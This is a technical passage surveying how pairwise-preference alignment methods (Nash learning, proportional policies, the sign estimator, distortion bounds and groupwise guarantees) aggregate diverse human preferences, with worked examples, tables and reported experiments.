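$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{y'}\pi^*(y')\,w(y,y')\Big).$$

This resembles the formula for ordinary reinforcement learning, but a response's score is its average win rate against the policy's own responses. The table shows the equation's solution for the 60/40 population with a uniform reference model.

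| Penalty strength β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.43 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Under a strong penalty, the opponent stays close to the reference model and often writes C, which B always beats. B then comes out slightly ahead, as in a Borda count. The majority's choice leads only when the penalty is weak enough for C to become rare. These values of β aren't comparable with those for Bradley–Terry scores, because win rates range only from 0 to 1.

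In both the reversed-pair and uniform populations, every policy wins exactly half the time against every other. Every policy therefore solves the game unless there is a penalty for departing from the reference model, in which case the solution is the reference model. A pairwise preference model can represent any table of win rates, including Condorcet cycles, so it removes misspecification, but it adds no information about who holds which ranking.

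Exact ties are also fragile. Suppose the developer estimates each of the three win rates from a separate finite sample, so that sampling error gives each contest a narrow winner at random. One response then beats both others with probability 3/4, and without a penalty the policy always writes it. The overall probability is 1/4 that this response is the paragraph, which nobody in the reversed-pair population ranks first.

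### When does the game produce varied answers?

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a policy that always gives the same response solves the game if and only if that response is a Condorcet winner. If a majority preferred some other response, the opponent could always give that one and win more than half the time. When a Condorcet winner exists, always giving it is the only solution.

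If no response beats every other by majority vote, the policy must mix at least three responses. If it mixed only two, a majority would prefer one of them to the other, and an opponent who always wrote the preferred one would come out ahead. A Condorcet cycle doesn't always force a mixture. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the policy always writes the fourth.

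Their condition assumes no ties, so it doesn't cover the reversed-pair population. That population has no Condorcet winner, but always writing the paragraph is still a solution.

They also calculate how often a panel of labellers has a Condorcet winner. If m labellers, at least three, draw their rankings of n responses from a Plackett–Luce model with bounded weights, the probability is of order

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$$

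up to logarithmic factors. For three labellers this is $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the probability. For any even number of labellers it is 1/n. The probability still approaches zero if a minority of the panel, within a limit that depends on its size, holds arbitrary rankings.

Liu, Long and colleagues take this as evidence that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences without a penalty. But the result, like their theorem on cycles, applies to a small panel of voters, not to the population they are drawn from. If one response has the highest weight, a developer who knew the population's win rates would get a policy that always writes that response. The variety comes from small samples of voters, so more labels per pair could remove it.

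When a policy mixes its answers, how often it gives each one also need not match how many people rank that answer first. Suppose 45% of a population ranks the responses A, B, C; 30% ranks them B, C, A; and 25% ranks them C, A, B. A beats B with 70% of the vote, B beats C with 75%, and C beats A with 55%. In the game's only solution, the policy gives A 50% of the time, B 10% and C 40%. B appears far less often than C, although more people rank B first. C appears so often because it beats A, the policy's most common answer.

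### Answers in proportion to first choices

Kim and colleagues want each response to appear roughly as often as people rank it first. They can't guarantee an exact match, because win rates generally don't determine first-choice shares. Instead they use the upper bound on each share, which is the response's lowest win rate, $u_i$. Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to this bound:

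$$u_i=\min_{j\ne i}w_{ij},\qquad \pi(i)=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

Since a response's true share is at most $u_i$, the policy gives it at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ times that share. A developer can calculate this factor from the win rates. If the bounds add up to 1, each bound must equal the true share, so the policy matches the true shares exactly.

| Population | First choices (A, B, C) | Nash learning, no penalty | Proportional policy |
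|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 60%, 40%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 60%, 40%, 0% |
| 45/30/25 cycle | 45%, 30%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% | 45%, 30%, 25% |
| Reversed pair | 50%, 0%, 50% | Any policy | One third each |
| Uniform | One third each | Any policy | One third each |

The guarantee limits how far a response's probability can fall below the share of people who favour it, but not how far it can rise above that share. In the reversed-pair population, all three bounds are 50%, so the policy writes A and C at least two thirds as often as people favour them. But it also writes B a third of the time, although B is nobody's favourite.

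Kim and colleagues prove that no method using only win rates can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its first-choice share in all populations, where M is the number of responses. If every pair of responses is tied, any response could be the favourite of half the population, so the safest choice is to give each one 1/M of the time, which is 2/M of one half. The limit is therefore two thirds of the first-choice share for three responses and 2% for a hundred.

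The policy satisfies four axioms. Moving a response up in some people's rankings never makes it less likely (monotonicity). If everybody prefers one response to another, the preferred one is at least as likely (Pareto efficiency). The third axiom is the proportionality guarantee. The fourth limits manipulation. If a share w of people rank a response first, they can't raise its probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting their preferences.

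Lying can even backfire under the proportional policy. In the 60/40 population, the larger group benefits under Borda's rule from claiming to rank the responses A, C, B. Under the proportional policy, the same lie raises the bound for C from 0 to 40% and lowers A's probability from 60% to 43%. Nash learning has no comparable limit. Kim and colleagues construct a population of three almost equal groups in which one group can push its favourite's probability close to 100% by misreporting.

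Proportional answers conflict with majority choice. If 60% of people prefer A in a choice between A and B, a rule that always selects the Condorcet winner never writes B, which leaves 40% of people without any answers they favour. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter s that moves gradually between the two goals:

$$\pi(i)\propto u_i\,e^{s u_i}.$$

At s = 0, this is the proportional policy. As s grows, the probability of the response with the highest bound approaches 100%, and a Condorcet winner always has the highest bound. In the 60/40 population, A's probability is 60% at s = 0, 65% at s = 1 and 92% at s = 10.

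Near-copies are a problem for a language model, which can phrase one answer in many ways. Suppose the one-line answer in the 60/40 population has ten versions, and people's preferences among them are random. Each version then ties with the other nine, so its bound is 50%, while the paragraph's bound is still 40%. Together, the ten versions get 93% of the probability, although only 60% of people want a one-line answer. A developer would have to group similar responses before calculating the bounds.

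### Tests of proportional answers

Kim and colleagues tested their policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, from which they drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons at a time. The rankings let them check the policy against each film's actual first-choice share, the share of people who ranked it first. They measured the policy's win rate against random recommendations and its proportionality, which is the lowest ratio, across all films, of the policy's probability of recommending a film to that film's first-choice share.

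Reward-based training and Nash learning had win rates of 78% and 77%, but a proportionality of zero, because neither ever recommended some people's favourites. The proportional policy had a win rate of 60% and a proportionality of 0.49. The bounds averaged 0.19 per film, which Kim and colleagues consider meaningfully tight. But the true shares must average 0.05, so the average bound was nearly four times the average true share, and the bounds guaranteed a proportionality of only about 0.26.

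They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on three tasks. In the first, 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours. In the other two, the population was split 80/20 between two simulated groups, which differed in expertise in one task (a schoolchild or a PhD student) and in style in the other (friendly or unfriendly). GPT-4.1 wrote the groups' responses and classified the trained model's answers. The table compares the proportional policy with DPO and gives win rates against the model before fine-tuning.

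| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, DPO | Proportionality, proportional | Proportionality, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 62% | 86% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

The method clearly helped on style and made little difference on expertise. Even on colours, where the researchers could read the probabilities directly from the model, at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as people favoured it. In separate simulations with twenty alternatives and rankings generated in the same way, the win rates alone guaranteed a ratio of 0.34 on average. Most of the shortfall on colours therefore probably comes from training the network rather than from information missing from the comparisons. Kim and colleagues describe these results as initial evidence.

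### The order of average utility

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) aim to find the response with the highest average utility. They assume that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, because pooled comparisons can't identify this response in general. Under this assumption, for any two responses, preferences for the first that are stronger than average by some amount are as common as preferences that are weaker than average by the same amount.

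Let t be the average gap in utility between two responses, and let e be a random person's deviation from it. The win rate is the average of σ(t + e). It rises with t and, by symmetry, equals one half when t is zero, so a majority prefers whichever response has the higher average utility.

The sign estimator chooses scores whose order contradicts as few labels as possible, instead of maximising the likelihood. The standard fit is sensitive to the size of each majority, which also depends on how much people vary. The sign estimator uses only which option the majority prefers. It doesn't need to know who gave each label, and it doesn't need several labels per pair.

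With unrestricted scores, the method recovers the order of average utilities but not the gaps between them. If utilities are linear in known features, it recovers the direction of the average weight vector, provided the compared responses differ in every direction, including by small amounts. The vector's length remains unknown, which has the same effect on the final policy as not knowing the strength of the penalty. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the direction shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes about eight times as many comparisons.

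In the 60/40 population with equally sampled pairs, the order A, B, C agrees with 73% of labels, the highest of any order, so the sign estimator puts A first. The order B, A, C agrees with 67%. Whether A also has the highest average utility depends on how strongly each group feels, which can't be determined from rankings. In the reversed-pair population, every order agrees with half the labels, so the estimator doesn't favor any of them. This is correct under the symmetry assumption, because A, B and C then have the same average utility. They also do in the uniform population, so under this assumption the difference between the two populations doesn't affect average utility.

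Economists often assume that tastes are normally distributed, and therefore symmetric. But a population of two types with different utility gaps satisfies the symmetry assumption only if the types are equally large. In the earlier example, where 10% of people find response A offensive, the sign estimator wrongly ranks A first, as the standard fit does.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted a linear utility to each persona and treated the average of these utilities as the truth. Compared with the standard fit, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs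 ordered differently from the true average from 12% to 8%.

The personas weren't made to fit the method's symmetry assumption, so the method tolerated some violation of it. It also did better than an expectation–maximisation method that used records of who made each choice. The expectation–maximisation method improved on the standard fit with two types but got worse with three or five. These results come from one language model imitating 200 people, though, and two personas' choice probabilities differed by only about ten percentage points on average. The lay summary of the ICML 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator* also reports more accurate predictions on real human feedback, but gives no figures.

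Finding the order that contradicts the fewest labels is also computationally hard. Aouad and colleagues approximate the number of contradicted labels with a smooth function that they make steeper during training. The usual shortcut is a convex loss such as the logistic, but that would produce the standard fit again.

### The worst-case loss in average utility

Without an assumption like symmetry, a developer can still ask how bad the result could be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, give every person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A person prefers x to y with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))), where κ measures how reliably people choose what they like better. A method's distortion is the highest possible value, over all populations, of

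$$\frac{\text{average utility of the best policy}}{\text{average utility of the method's policy}},$$

with unlimited comparisons. If training keeps the policy within some distance of the reference model, the best policy must obey the same limit. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the possible average utility.

If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

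$$D(\kappa)=\frac{\kappa}{4\sigma(\kappa)-2}$$

when there are many responses. In the proof, a small minority has utility 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest. Everybody else has a tiny utility for all the other responses and none for the special one. With κ = 5 and a tiny utility of 0.01, a minority of about 2.5% is just large enough to tie every comparison. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, against 0.010 for the others, but the comparisons contain no sign of which response it is.

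Nash learning achieves this limit exactly. Gölz and colleagues first show that for any two utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

$$\sigma(\kappa(u-v))-\tfrac12\le\kappa\Big(\frac u4-\ell v\Big),\qquad \ell=\frac{\sigma(\kappa)-\frac12}{\kappa}.$$

The inequality holds because the logistic function's slope never exceeds 1/4, and its average slope from zero is at least ℓ over the range in question. Nash learning's policy wins at least half its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. When u is the utility of Nash learning's response and v is the utility of that best policy's response, the left side is therefore at least zero on average, and so is the right side. It follows that Nash learning's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the highest possible. The factor 1/(4ℓ) equals D(κ).

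Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training without a penalty is at most D(κ)² and, when κ is large, at least about κ, which is roughly twice the distortion of Nash learning.

| κ | Reliability at the largest possible gap | Nash learning | Reward-based, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When the policy must stay near the reference model, the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with κ, while Nash learning keeps its bound. A numerical version of the construction uses κ = 5 and three responses, a, b and c. For 97% of people, a has utility 0.2, b has 0 and c has 1. For the other 3%, b has utility 1 and the others have 0. People choose a over b about 71% of the time, and a's average utility is 0.194, against 0.03 for b. But if c appears in the data 150 times as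 often as a or b, the fitted rewards of a and b depend mostly on how often each beats c. Since b beats c 3.6% of the time and a does so 3.2% of the time, the fitted reward ranks b above a.

If the reference model hardly ever writes c, training can only shift probability between a and b. It chooses b, whose average utility is less than a sixth of a's. Nash learning uses the win rate of a over b directly and chooses a.

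The example requires comparisons from a very different source than the reference model. Developers often sample responses from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of reward-based training can become in that case. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, this distortion can be unbounded, even for a fixed κ.

These bounds are for the worst population, and a typical one may lose much less. They also depend on what a utility of zero means, which can't be determined from comparisons. In the example of the offensive response, suppose utilities are scaled so that the minority's gap is 1. If the majority gives B a utility of zero, the averages are 0.043 for A and 0.1 for B, so always writing A has a ratio of 2.3. If the majority instead gives A a utility of 1 and B slightly less, the averages are 0.90 and 0.96, and the ratio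 is 1.06. People's choices and the difference between the averages are the same in both cases.

The guarantee no longer holds for the two example populations, because people with settled rankings choose the same way however little they care, which corresponds to an unlimited κ. Always writing A for the 60/40 population loses almost no utility if everyone is nearly indifferent between A and B, but it loses almost all of it if the 60% get hardly any utility from any of the answers and the 40% care a great deal about B.

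### What each goal requires

Researchers disagree about which of these goals alignment should pursue. Gölz and colleagues call high average utility a minimal requirement for a model that serves diverse users. Kim and colleagues object that a policy can satisfy most people and still never reflect a minority's view. Liu, Long and colleagues say an advantage of Nash learning is that it selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

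| Goal | Information it needs | Do exact win rates provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what majorities prefer | The direction of each majority | Yes |
| Maximise average utility | How strongly people feel | Only with further assumptions, such as symmetry |
| Match people's first choices | First-choice shares | Usually only as bounds |

A developer who wants the majority's choice doesn't need to recover the distribution. For example, confusing the reversed-pair population with the uniform one does no harm, because neither has a majority. But if the developer wants proportional answers, the same confusion could mean that nobody would have picked a third of the answers. Preference matching has the same problem.

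A developer who wants to maximize average utility needs to know how strong people's preferences are, but not who holds which ranking. Even a complete count of everyone's rankings would leave out preference strength, so the developer might learn more from ratings, or from how often people change their answers, than from the distribution of rankings.

The goals also suit different prompts. On a factual question, an answer's popularity is a poor reason to give it, so proportional answers make little sense. Liu, Long and colleagues worry most about collapse to a single answer on prompts that ask for an opinion. Proportional answers also lower the win rate, as in the film example.

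Part of the conflict disappears if different people can receive different policies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to users whose group memberships the developer can observe, for instance from account settings. Groups may overlap, and each person in the training data gives one comparison. As data accumulate, the method simultaneously guarantees every group the distortion D(κ), relative to the best single policy for that group. Small groups need more data, because the error depends on how many of the sampled people belong to the group.

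In the reversed-pair population, if groups matched people's tastes, the policy could write one line for half the users and a full page for the other half. This would give everybody their favourite, which a single policy for everyone could not do. Brodkey and colleagues prove that groups unrelated to taste can't improve the worst-case bound. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the policy is free to give them, the group's distortion approaches 1.

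Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured average utility with held-out ratings. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.
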